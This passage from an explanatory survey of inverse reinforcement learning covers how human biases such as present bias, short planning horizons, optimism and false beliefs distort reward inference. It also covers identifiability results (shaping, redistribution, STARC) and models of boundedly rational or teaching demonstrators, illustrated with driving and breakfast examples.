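| Myopic discounting | γ is smaller | Later rewards count for too little |
| Short horizon | Planning stops after h steps | She ignores anything further away |
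| Hyperbolic discounting | The discount depends on the value of what comes later | She discounts the near future steeply and the far future less |

Optimism replaces the true probabilities with

P_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω × (r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)))

where a positive ω makes good outcomes seem more likely. Take the driver who can save one minute on a safe road, or save or lose three minutes at a level crossing that is open half the time. With ω = 0.2, she believes the crossing is open 77% of the time. That road then seems to save 1.6 minutes on average instead of 0, so she prefers it to the safe one. An observer who assumes she knows the true odds will conclude that she likes something else about the crossing road.

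For extremal bias, the equation becomes

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × max(r(s, a, s′), (1 − α) r(s, a, s′) + α V(s′))

With α = 1, only the best moment counts. Someone with this bias would prefer a holiday with one day worth 5 units and nine worth nothing over one with ten days worth 4 units each.

### Treating a biased person as merely noisy

Chan and colleagues first used 20 small random environments. Each had ten states with two actions per state, and each action could lead to either of two states. Three states had rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

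The researchers scored the result by its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer finally gives to the true reward. Lower scores are better. An observer who starts with equal probabilities and learns nothing scores log 64, or 4.16. The score for the observer of the doughnut eater rises from 0.69 to 12.

When the observer assumed that biased people were merely noisy, with β = 10, its inferences could be worse than the starting probabilities. This mistaken assumption mattered far more than which bias the person had. It did similar harm in a driving simulation.

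They also illustrate the problem on a small grid with one reward near the person and another further away. Someone who plans at most four steps ahead goes to the nearer reward because she doesn't consider the other. An observer who assumes she is merely noisy concludes that the nearer reward is worth almost as much as the further one, or more.

The use of log loss and β = 10 makes the exponential model look especially bad in this comparison. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes without limit. Suppose an observer is almost certain of the true reward nine times out of ten, but the tenth time gives it a probability of 10^−20. Their average log loss is 4.6, which is worse than that of an observer who learned nothing, even though their best guess is usually right. Setting β = 10 also makes confident mistakes more likely. At that value, the model assigns a probability of only about 1 in 22,000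 to choosing an option one unit worse than the alternative, so a single biased choice can nearly rule out the true reward. A lower β would probably have reduced the damage.

### How a bias can reveal a preference

Chan and colleagues also tested an observer who knew the exact bias and its strength. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except prospect bias, when set to its best value, gave better inferences than perfect rationality, although the researchers had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. Strong optimism helped most, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and noise with β = 10. Many other settings made inference worse, particularly the extreme ones.

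The name "illusion of control" is misleading for n = 0.1. At that setting, a 90% chance feels like 55%, so the person underestimates her control.

Biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour because it may depend on details of the reward that don't affect the best plan. The researchers give an example on a five-by-five grid of ice with holes. A distant square is worth 4 units, and a nearer one is worth either 1 or 0. Either way, a rational person makes a detour around a hole to reach the distant square, so her behaviour doesn't reveal what the nearer square is worth. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer square if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0. An observer who knows how far ahead she plans can therefore tell the two rewards apart.

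The driving task works in the same way. A driver wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the observer considers four rewards that differ in how much she cares about keeping up her speed. If she plans seven time steps ahead, she merges between the two cars under all four. If she plans three or five steps ahead, she still merges when she cares little about speed, but goes off the road to overtake the car in front when she cares enough about it.

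| Planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% |

With four candidates, 25% is where the observer started, so they learned almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead.

Even ordinary noise can reveal how strongly a driver prefers the faster of two roads. A perfect driver always takes it, whether it saves one minute or three. At β = 1, a noisy driver takes it 73% of the time when it saves one minute and 95% of the time when it saves three. Chan and colleagues prove that noisy behaviour can identify the reward exactly in cases where perfect behaviour gives no information about it. However, the proof assumes that the observer knows the exact choice probabilities. An observer who had to estimate them from trips could tell a saving of eight minutes from one of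 nine only by distinguishing a mistake every 3,000 trips from one every 8,000.

The researchers suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that a robot can learn more from them. They acknowledge that benefiting from a bias in this way requires a precise model of it.

### The right kind of bias at the wrong strength

A less precise model of the demonstrator's bias can still be much better than none. When the observer assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, inference was in many cases much better than under the exponential model. It was also better when the observer confused two kinds of short-sightedness, myopic discounting and a short planning horizon.

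The breakfast example shows how much an observer can recover with a roughly correct model. The table gives the odds after eight doughnuts and two healthy breakfasts, for observers who differ in how much weight they assume she gives to later benefits.

| Assumed weight on later benefits | Odds after ten breakfasts |
|---|---|
| 100% (no bias) | 160,000 to 1 for the wrong preference |
| 70% | 11 to 1 for the wrong preference |
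| 50% | 5 to 1 for the true preference |
| One third (correct) | 24 to 1 for the true preference |
| 10% | 40 to 1 for the true preference |

The observer can recover her true preference by assuming a weight of 50%, but not by assuming 70%. Overestimating the bias does no harm in this example, but only because she is biased. Someone with no present bias who prefers doughnuts by 1.4 units would leave the same record, and an observer who assumed a weight of one third would favour the wrong preference at odds of 24 to 1.

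In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) gradually varied the strength of a bias. A simulated person on a grid could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer square worth 1 unit, and an observer inferred the value of the goal. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too much. The error in the inferred reward grew with the gap between how the person behaved and how the observer assumed they would behave, and small gaps caused only small errors. The paper also proves that a tiny gap can cause a huge error in the worst case, but the demonstrator in that proof is artificial.

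They also used data from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then moved the observer's assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this program. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the model approached the players' behaviour. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the correct model and could move directly towards it, which an observer cannot do when the bias is unknown.

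### Why more behaviour may not settle the question

An observer could try to identify a bias by choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data. Noise is simple to describe, so the observer might start by assuming that people are rational apart from random errors. This works if the errors really are random, but a bias has a pattern, and random errors become a less plausible explanation of that pattern as the data grow.

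Anchoring is an example of a systematic error. In one experiment, researchers asked American students whether they would buy a product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked how much they would pay. Students with higher numbers tended to offer more. Suppose students value a keyboard at $30, with random variation of about $5, and each answer moves a fifth of the way towards the student's number. Each answer is then, on average, about 2.6 times as likely under a theory that includes the effect of the number as under one with only random variation around $30. After twenty answers, the ratio exceeds a hundred million to one.

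But two explanations of the pattern remain. The students may value the keyboard at $30 and have an anchoring bias, or they may have no bias and actually value a keyboard more after thinking of a large number. Both theories predict the same answers and are about equally simple. An observer who insisted on simple preferences and attributed everything complicated to bias would treat the complicated preferences people do have, for instance about food and music, as mistakes.

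Steinhardt and Evans describe a wider range of errors that have the same effect. An observer can be wrong about what a person knows. Someone who walks to a closed café may seem to want a walk, and someone who keeps forgetting a password may seem to enjoy resetting it. The observer may also see too little of a person's life to recognise a long-term plan. Internet records might show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or internship the reading was for.

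Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task and does it on the last one. The work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and finishing earlier is slightly better. A rational person would either do the task on the first day or never do it. Steinhardt and Evans compared an observer who assumes noisy optimality with one who also considers that Alice may discount the future hyperbolically. After Alice has waited six days, the first observer is very confident that she doesn't think the task is worth the effort, while the second never becomes confident of this.

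When Alice finally does the work, the first observer's estimate of how much she values it returns roughly to where it started. That observer was also estimating how noisy Alice is, and their model can explain the whole sequence only if she is very noisy. The observer has dropped a false belief but learned almost nothing from nine days of behaviour.

A model that includes discounting helps in Alice's case, but Steinhardt and Evans think some cases are harder. They imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would continue smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. A theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of hypothetical situations, but he may smoke only because he is addicted. They argue that standard IRL would not find his true values even with unlimited data from random situations of this kind. One proposal is to rely on choices people make after careful reflection,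 but Steinhardt and Evans think it would be hard to turn this into a workable algorithm.

### How much harm biases do

A common reply is that many biases are too mild to cause such extreme errors. Shah and colleagues found partial support for this in experiments with simulated people on grids with seven reward squares. The simulated people included *naive* discounters, who don't expect to give in to a nearby temptation, and *sophisticated* ones, who expect it and plan a route that avoids it. The researchers inferred the rewards with a neural network trained on noisily optimal behaviour, then found the best plan for the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned.

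| Bias | Person otherwise made no errors | Person was also noisy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 91% |
| Naive hyperbolic discounting | 74% | 77% |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic discounting | 77% | 75% |
| Short horizon | 77% | 91% |
| Overconfidence about outcomes | 71% | 84% |
| Underconfidence about outcomes | 75% | 91% |

The biases hardly changed the result when people were not noisy. Among noisy people, hyperbolic discounting lowered it by about 15 percentage points and overconfidence by about 7, while the other two biases made no difference. In another test, where the observer used an exact planning method that assumed nearly optimal behaviour, noise that the observer had not allowed for did far more harm than bias. The observer earned between 87% and 99% of the maximum after learning from people who were biased but not noisy, and only 9% after learning from a noisy person without a bias.

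These results look much better than Chan and colleagues' partly because Shah and colleagues measured whether the observer could find a good plan, not whether it could identify the exact reward. They suggest that a person who eventually reaches the best square reveals its location, which is almost all the observer needs. An overconfident person may take a riskier path to the same square. Present bias does more harm in the breakfast example because it changes which option the woman usually ends up with.

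For the same reason, lowering β can account for some biases but not others. If the woman counted later benefits at 70% of their value instead of a third, she would choose the healthy breakfast 62% of the time, as would an unbiased person with β = 0.25. A lower β would then describe her choices correctly. With her actual bias, no positive β does. At β = 0.1, the odds favour the wrong preference by only 3 to 1 after ten breakfasts, but they reach the same 160,000 to 1 after a hundred. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' finding that fitting β helped with some simulated biases but not with optimism. They warn against treating all human behaviour as noisily rational, especially where safety is at stake.

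Horter and colleagues' method lowers β only for choices that seem biased, based on the chosen answer rather than the question. Someone who gets the Linda problem right therefore keeps a high β, while the answers of people who get it wrong are given less weight. Applying the method to the breakfasts, though, would require already knowing that eating the doughnut was the mistake.

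## What the model can identify and how much error it tolerates

An observer can misread a demonstrator because the behavioural model is wrong, but even under a correct model, several rewards may explain the same behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator follows the exponential model exactly. The observer knows the discount factor, β and the probability of every chance event, and has watched long enough to know the exact probability of each action. The observer still could not detect two kinds of change to the reward.

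### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same

*Potential shaping* moves reward between earlier and later steps. It attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, suppose one of the driver's routes crosses a bridge and γ is 0.9. Giving the bridge a potential of 5 and every other place a potential of 0 adds 4.5 to the reward for the step that reaches the bridge and subtracts 5 from the reward for the step that leaves it. The loss comes one step later, so when she chooses a route it is discounted to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and cancels the bonus. An observer therefore can't tell whether she enjoys reaching the bridge and dislikes leaving it by exactly these amounts or has no feelings about bridges. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell,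 1999) introduced shaping and proved that it never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the dynamics.

*Redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of a single action without changing the average. At the level crossing, where the barrier is up half the time, the driver gains 3 if it is up and loses 3 if it is down. A driver who loves watching trains might instead lose 3 if it is up and gain 3 if it is down. The average is 0 for both drivers, and both have to choose a road before they can see the barrier, so under the action-level and causal entropy models they take the crossing road equally often. Redistribution can also assign any reward to a result that never happens, such as turning left and ending up on the road to the right.

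Skalse and Abate prove that, under the action-level and causal entropy models, shaping and redistribution are the only changes to the reward that the observer cannot detect from behaviour. Neither changes how the reward ranks policies in that environment. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The observer can therefore learn which of any two policies the demonstrator would prefer, as well as which policy is best.

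### How mistakes carry this information

In the exponential model, the odds between two actions depend on the difference in their Q-values. An observer who knows that β is 1 can therefore calculate from the driver's choices among her three routes that the ring road is one unit worse than the motorway and the river road is three units worse.

If the driver never made mistakes, the observer would see her take only the motorway and couldn't tell which of the other two roads is better. If the motorway closed, the observer would know which road to recommend to the noisy driver but not to the perfect one.

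The same calculation works at every junction. Action probabilities give each action's *shortfall*, the amount by which its Q-value is below the best one in that state. They don't give V(s), the value of being in the state at all. The observer can choose any values for V(s) and then work out the rewards:

average reward(s, a) = V(s) − shortfall(s, a) − γ × average of V(s′)

Choosing different values for V(s) is the same as potential shaping. The equation also determines only the average reward over the possible next states, so reward can be redistributed among those states without changing that average. The same argument applies to the causal entropy model, with soft values in place of the optimal ones.

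A perfect demonstrator reveals at most which shortfalls are zero. Skalse and Abate prove that this is generally not enough to rank all policies, and that it always suffices only when the task has one state and two actions. The demonstrations may not even reveal all the best policies. If two roads are equally good and the driver always takes the same one, a reward that makes the other road worse fits her behaviour just as well.

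### Why the guarantee stops at the edge of the environment

The ranking is certain to be right only for the dynamics and discount factor under which the observer watched the demonstrator. Suppose one possible reward for the level crossing is 300 when the barrier is up and −300 when it is down, and another reverses the signs. Both average 0 when the barrier is up half the time, so both fit the driver's behaviour. If a new timetable raises that share to 51%, the crossing road averages 6 under the first reward and −6 under the second. The safe road's reward is 1, so the crossing road is the better choice only under the first reward.

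Skalse and Abate give a similar example on a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 3 for moving right and 0 for each diagonal averages 1, and so does a reward of −3 for moving right and 3 for each diagonal. On a grid that isn't slippery, going right earns 3 under the first reward and −3 under the second.

A change in the discount factor has the same effect through shaping. Suppose the driver can go straight to work or stop at a café on the way. Adding 900 for reaching the café and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it makes no difference at γ = 0.9, because the later 1,000 is discounted to 900. At γ = 0.89, it is discounted to 890, so stopping at the café gains 10 units. With larger amounts, an even smaller change in γ would reverse her preference.

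Skalse and Abate measure such differences with a distance between rewards that they call STARC. They compute it by removing everything that shaping and redistribution can change, rescaling both rewards to the same size, and halving the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike and 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. When the distance is small, following one reward can lose only a small share of the gap between the best and worst achievable returns under the other. The time-only and turn-averse rewards for the three routes are 0.81 apart.

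If the dynamics change even slightly, some pairs of rewards that fitted the old behaviour are 1 apart in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that the agent's actions affect what happens next.

The observer can avoid some of this ambiguity by restricting the rewards they consider. Requiring that the reward for an action not depend on its result rules out redistribution, and allowing only one transition in the environment to have a reward rules out shaping. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model has 22 weights for a whole city, which leaves much less room for shaping than a separate number for every transition would. A restriction helps only if the demonstrator's true reward satisfies it.

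Another approach is to watch the same person in several environments. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studied the causal entropy model with rewards that depend only on the state and action. According to Skalse and Abate, it showed that combining environments reduces the ambiguity. In the crossing example, when the barrier is up half the time, the observer learns only that the rewards of the two outcomes average 0. If the observer also sees the driver when the barrier is up 90% of the time, and infers an average of 2.4, the only rewards that fit both are 3 and −3. This requires the driver to want the same things in both environments, and the environments to differ in a way that separates the remaining candidate rewards.

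### Which wrong models still give the right answer

Now suppose the demonstrator follows some other rule, but the observer still looks for a reward that reproduces the observed probabilities under the assumed model. According to Skalse and Abate, a model that identifies the reward well enough when it is correct gives the right answer in this case only if the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model predicts for *some* reward equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent if they give the same best policies or the same ranking of all policies, depending on which the observer needs.

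An observer who assumes the action-level model will find the right best policies if the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often. In symbols, the requirement for every state is

argmax_a P(a | s) = argmax_a Q\*(s, a)

where argmax means the action or actions with the highest value. The probabilities don't have to be exponential. For example, a driver whose choices are inversely proportional to travel time still takes the motorway most often, so the observer will correctly conclude that it is best for her.

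The woman with present bias does not meet this condition, because she usually eats the doughnut even though she values the healthy breakfast more. A demonstrator who follows the causal entropy model may not meet it either. In the example with one good route through turn A and five worse routes through turn B, that demonstrator takes B 65% of the time. An observer who assumes the action-level model would conclude that B is 0.6 minutes better, when it is one minute worse.

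Ranking all policies correctly is much harder. The action-level model guarantees a correct ranking only if the demonstrator follows the same model with a different β, and the causal entropy model's guarantee is equally narrow. Both guarantees also assume that the observer can rescale the reward, which the observer in Ghosal and colleagues' grid could not do.

| Model the observer assumes | Finds the right best policies if | Finds the right ranking of all policies if |
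|---|---|---|
| Action-level | The best action is always the most likely, and every action sometimes occurs | Only β is wrong |
| Causal entropy | No simple condition | Only β is wrong |
| Optimality | The model is exactly right, and every best action sometimes occurs | Almost never, even if the model is right |

A small error in the inferred reward can be enough to rank some policies incorrectly. The driver who chooses each route with probability inversely proportional to its travel time is an example. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that the ring road is 0.095 units worse than the motorway and the river road 0.262 units worse. The order is right, but the second gap is 2.75 times the first instead of three times. Taking the motorway on 65% of days and the river road on the rest averages 11.05 minutes, slightly longer than the ring road's 11, but under the inferred reward it is slightly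 better than the ring road. These two policies are therefore ranked incorrectly, although the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is only about 0.02.

The exponential models tolerate a wrong β because it only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. The optimality model predicts the same behaviour whatever the reward's scale, so its errors cannot be confined to the scale in this way. Skalse and Abate expect other models to resemble the exponential ones in this respect. They prove that any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward must respond to the reward's scale, unless it predicts the same behaviour for every reward.

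### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one on the STARC scale. Assuming 0.89 when the true value is 0.9, for example, is enough to lose this guarantee. The result covers the action-level, causal entropy and optimality models, and also holds when the assumed dynamics are slightly wrong. They find the result for discounting surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

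The proof relies on the ambiguity described above. Anyone who uses the inferred reward must choose a discount factor. Because the observer assumed a different factor from the demonstrator's, the chosen factor must differ from at least one of them. If it differs from the observer's, rewards that fit the behaviour equally well can be 1 apart under the chosen factor, and the observer has no basis for choosing between them. If it differs from the demonstrator's, two people whose rewards are opposite under the chosen factor can behave identically. The observer then infers the same reward for both, which must be at least 0.5 away from at least one of their true rewards.

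The theorem therefore shows that a large error is possible, not that it is likely. To make such an error in the café example, the observer would have to infer a bonus of 900 for reaching a café and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. An algorithm that penalises large weights would hardly ever infer these values. If no reward exceeds 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the value of a reward one step away by at most 0.1. The errors can still add up over a long task. A steady reward of 10 per step is worth 100 in total at γ = 0.9 and about 91 at γ = 0.89.

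People may not discount by a constant factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies demonstrators who do not, particularly those who discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + kt. In the paper's example, k = 1, and the rewards are −1 for joining a gym, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit afterwards. Before joining, a person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. Once they have joined, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

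Only a constant discount factor avoids such reversals. Without one, the best plan depends on when the person judges it, so Skalse and Abate had to define new versions of the action-level model for these demonstrators. They prove that such demonstrators' behaviour is generally not enough to identify the correct optimal policy, even when the observer uses the right model. Adding hyperbolic discounting to the behavioural model would correct the mismatch but not remove this ambiguity.

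### When the observed behaviour is slightly off

An observer usually estimates the demonstrator's choice probabilities from a limited record, so the estimates will be slightly wrong even if the model is correct. Skalse and Abate prove that a behavioural model tolerates such small errors exactly when very different rewards always produce clearly different behaviour. This condition fails for every *continuous* model, meaning one in which a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behaviour. The action-level and causal entropy models are both continuous.

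The problem appears when the demonstrator is almost indifferent. At β = 1, a driver who prefers the motorway to the ring road by 0.01 units takes the motorway 50.25% of the time, and a driver with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. Their rewards are opposites, with a STARC distance of 1, but an observer would need about 160,000 trips just to tell either driver reliably from someone with no preference.

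Skalse and Abate note that this proof uses only rewards very close to zero, which they expect to be unlikely. An appendix to their paper proves that requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't solve the problem. Enough potential shaping can make a reward as large as required without affecting behaviour, and the preference between the roads can still be only 0.01. The observer would need a minimum for the part of the reward that shaping and redistribution can't change, which means assuming that the demonstrator is not almost indifferent.

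Very consistent behaviour causes a similar difficulty. Suppose one reward makes the ring road 100 units worse than the motorway and the river road 200 units worse, and a second reward swaps those two numbers. The driver practically always takes the motorway under both rewards, but the rewards are 0.5 apart.

How much harm this does depends on why the behaviour is nearly random. STARC does not measure how much is at stake. If the driver's preference is worth only a hundredth of a minute, a wrong recommendation makes her worse off by only that much. But a driver with β = 0.01 whose preference is worth a full minute also takes the better road 50.25% of the time, and the wrong recommendation makes her worse off by a minute on every trip.

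### When a small modelling error stays small

Hong and colleagues study the same question for a finite record of behaviour, and they also begin with a negative result. Given any record and any assumed model in a task with a continuous range of actions, they construct a demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

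In their example, someone chooses a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ sets the reward, which favours numbers near 0 when θ is close to 0 and numbers near 1 when θ is close to 1. If the only recorded choice is 0.9, an observer using the model infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that when θ is below 0.001, the demonstrator is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they choose a number in it less than one time in a thousand, so the model describes them almost perfectly. Even so, a value of θ near 0 is by far the best explanation of the recorded choice.

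Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice. The quirk has to occur exactly at the recorded action, and a record drawn from this demonstrator would rarely contain that action.

Their positive result is an upper limit on the average error. Under two assumptions, the squared error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the gap between the demonstrator's behaviour and the model's prediction:

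average of |θ_inferred − θ_true|² ≤ (2/c) × average relative entropy

The left side averages over possible records. The right side averages over the states the demonstrator visits and compares their choices with the model's prediction for their true reward, so a more accurate behavioural model lowers the limit on the error.

The first assumption is that only one reward fits the data best. The second, strong log-concavity, roughly requires that once raising a reward parameter has started to make an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. For instance, raising the reward for chocolate should never make someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. The number c measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. Hong and colleagues expect many natural biases to satisfy the second assumption, but they give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

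How useful the limit is depends on the range of possible weights, as the two routes to the factory show. One route has a left turn. Suppose the true weight on a left turn is −1.10, so the model predicts left turns on 25% of trips, but the drivers actually turn left on 20%. The relative entropy is 0.007. If weights can range from −3 to 3, c is 0.045 and the limit on the error is about 0.56. The observer infers −1.39, so the actual error is 0.29. If weights can range from −10 to 10, c falls to 0.000045 and the limit rises to almost 18, nearly the full width of the range, which is 20. The limit is so loose because the likelihood is almost flat at the extremes, where drivers hardly ever make mistakes. The same flatness made very consistent drivers hard to tell apart.

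Hong and colleagues also prove that the gap in behaviour grows at most in proportion to an error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics. Their limit on the resulting reward error is compatible with Skalse and Abate's results because it requires a unique best-fitting reward, which excludes the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's proofs depend on. The limits can also be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit allows a relative entropy as high as 9, while predicting that all five actions are equally likely would never give a value above about 1.6.

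In experiments on three grids, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the change in behaviour that a person's false belief caused. The error depended more on the size of that change than on how false the belief was. On one grid, behaviour changed fastest and the reward error grew fastest when the person underestimated the risk of slipping. The pattern was similar in Lunar Lander when simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft, and when they had not finished learning the game.

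Skalse and Abate criticise this approach, saying that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring errors by the squared difference between parameters. By that measure, preferring the motorway by 0.01 and preferring the ring road by 0.01 are almost the same, although they lead to opposite recommendations. Multiplying every weight by ten, which changes no recommendation, counts as a large error.

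Much of the disagreement comes from how many rewards each paper allows. Skalse and Abate's theorems let the reward vary freely for every combination of state, action and next state, which is when shaping and redistribution can cause the largest problems. Hong and colleagues' experiments each had one unknown number, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so few different rewards could explain the same behaviour. Hong and colleagues' results are encouraging for tasks where the observer knows the form of the reward and needs to learn only a few values. They provide much less evidence about models such as Google's, which gives every road segment its own number.

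## Modelling or learning the demonstrator's errors

An observer who suspects a bias can keep most of the exponential model. The standard Q-value assumes that the demonstrator knows how the world works, plans to the end, discounts at a constant rate and acts only to do the task. Researchers have replaced each of these assumptions, and most have kept the exponential to cover the remaining errors. LESS and the Boltzmann policy distribution change the noise model instead. A more ambitious approach is to learn the demonstrator's whole decision rule from data, but this requires a further assumption.

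### Temptation and closed restaurants

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, changed how the demonstrator discounts and what she knows. Their demonstrator discounts hyperbolically. Suppose she divides a reward d steps away by 1 + d. A doughnut shop worth 4 units is three steps away, and a vegetarian café worth 10 is two steps beyond it. At the start, the doughnut is worth 4/4 = 1 and the café 10/6 = 1.67, so she prefers the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 4 and the café 10/3 = 3.33, so she prefers the doughnut. A naive discounter doesn't foresee this change, so she sets off for the café and ends up in the shop. A sophisticated discounter does foresee it, so if a seven-step route to the café avoids the shop, she takes that route, because 10/8 = 1.25 is better than 1.

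She then chooses each step with exponential noise. Her Q-values account for the mistakes she expects to make later, so neither the action-level model nor the causal entropy model fits her.

The observer jointly infers what each restaurant is worth to her, which ones she believes are open, how steeply she discounts, whether she is naive or sophisticated, and how noisy her choices are. In one case, she eats at the doughnut shop on two days out of three and on the other day takes the long way round to the café. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 59% that she prefers the café, because a sophisticated planner has a good reason for the detour, whereas counting meals would suggest that she prefers doughnuts. If the model leaves out time inconsistency, the observer infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise. The probability that she prefers the café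 rises above 59% if the observer starts out thinking that high noise is less likely.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three days to 50 people, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. They count this as agreement with the model, but guessing would produce about the same result. Their other experiments are more convincing. When 120 people knew that she was familiar with the restaurants and usually chose the café, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of her route. People who knew nothing about her often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing that the noodle shop she was heading for was closed.

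People therefore don't always interpret one another as merely noisy. But these experiments compare the algorithm with human judges, who may be wrong about what someone wants. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard.

### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, kept the causal entropy model but computed its soft Q-values from the person's beliefs about the dynamics. They first estimated these beliefs by watching the person do tasks with known rewards.

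Suppose the driver thinks the motorway takes 12 minutes because of roadworks that ended last month. It really takes 10, and the ring road takes 11. On errands where only speed matters, she takes the ring road 73% of the time, which at β = 1 implies that she believes it is one minute faster. On her own trips she takes it 88% of the time. An observer who assumes that she knows the true times will infer a liking for the ring road worth three minutes, while one who has learned her belief from the errands will infer a liking worth one minute.

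A person's actions on a single known task aren't enough to infer what she believes each action does, because they would also fit the belief that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks, and in some experiments they also assumed that the effect a person expects from one action is the real effect of another.

In a simulated grid, ordinary causal entropy IRL failed to learn the rewards of people with badly wrong beliefs, but it learned them accurately when given estimates of those beliefs. Estimating beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

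They also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers built an assistant that worked out where each action would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real one. With its help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

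This is good evidence that the estimated beliefs are useful, but not that the players held them. Players who understood the game perfectly but reacted too slowly would also appear to believe that it ran slowly. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help players whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version. The study with real players tested only assistance, not whether the method infers people's rewards correctly.

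### Plans that stop short

Even someone with accurate beliefs can't think through every consequence. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who looks ahead for a while, carries out a partial plan towards the most promising situation she found, and then plans again. She also replans if something unexpected happens. The number of situations she considers each time is random, and very long searches are rare.

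The exponential is inside the search. She is more likely to explore a situation next if its estimated total cost is low:

P(explore s) ∝ exp(−(cost so far + estimated cost to the goal) / γ)

In this formula, γ sets how random the demonstrator's search for a plan is and is not a discount factor. Once she has a plan, she follows it exactly.

Errors therefore last as long as the plan that contains them. Suppose the demonstrator walks five steps in the wrong direction, and each wrong step lowers her total reward by two units because she has to walk back. With two directions to choose from, the action-level model at β = 1 gives each wrong step a probability of 12%, and all five together a probability of about one in 40,000. If she instead chose a bad five-step plan, she made only one mistake.

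The model can also infer a goal that the person fails to reach. In one example, a player in a game of keys and doors wants a blue gem. The player uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, not realising that it needed to collect two other keys, and gets stuck. An optimal player who wanted the gem would never do this, but one who plans only a short way ahead might, and the model correctly infers the goal.

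Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keep a set of hypotheses, each a goal and a partial plan, and extend a plan only when the person's actions reach its end. This avoids solving the whole task for every possible goal. They report better accuracy than Bayesian IRL, often with orders of magnitude less computation. A later version, used in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), adds exponential noise back to the actions, so that a person with limited foresight can also fail to follow her own plan.

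### Demonstrators who are teaching

People who know that someone is learning from them may behave differently. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, start from the action-level model of someone who is just doing a task. They calculate what an observer would conclude from each possible trajectory, and assume that a teacher chooses according to those conclusions:

P(teacher shows the trajectory) ∝ (observer's resulting belief in the true reward)^α

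A larger α means a more careful teacher. Take the driver who minds a left turn as much as a minute, and an observer who thinks it equally likely that she cares only about time. At β = 1 and α = 1, the probabilities are:

| Route | If she is just driving | Observer's belief in the truth after seeing it | If she is teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 9% | 11% | 7% |
| Ring road | 67% | 72% | 42% |
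| River road | 24% | 87% | 51% |

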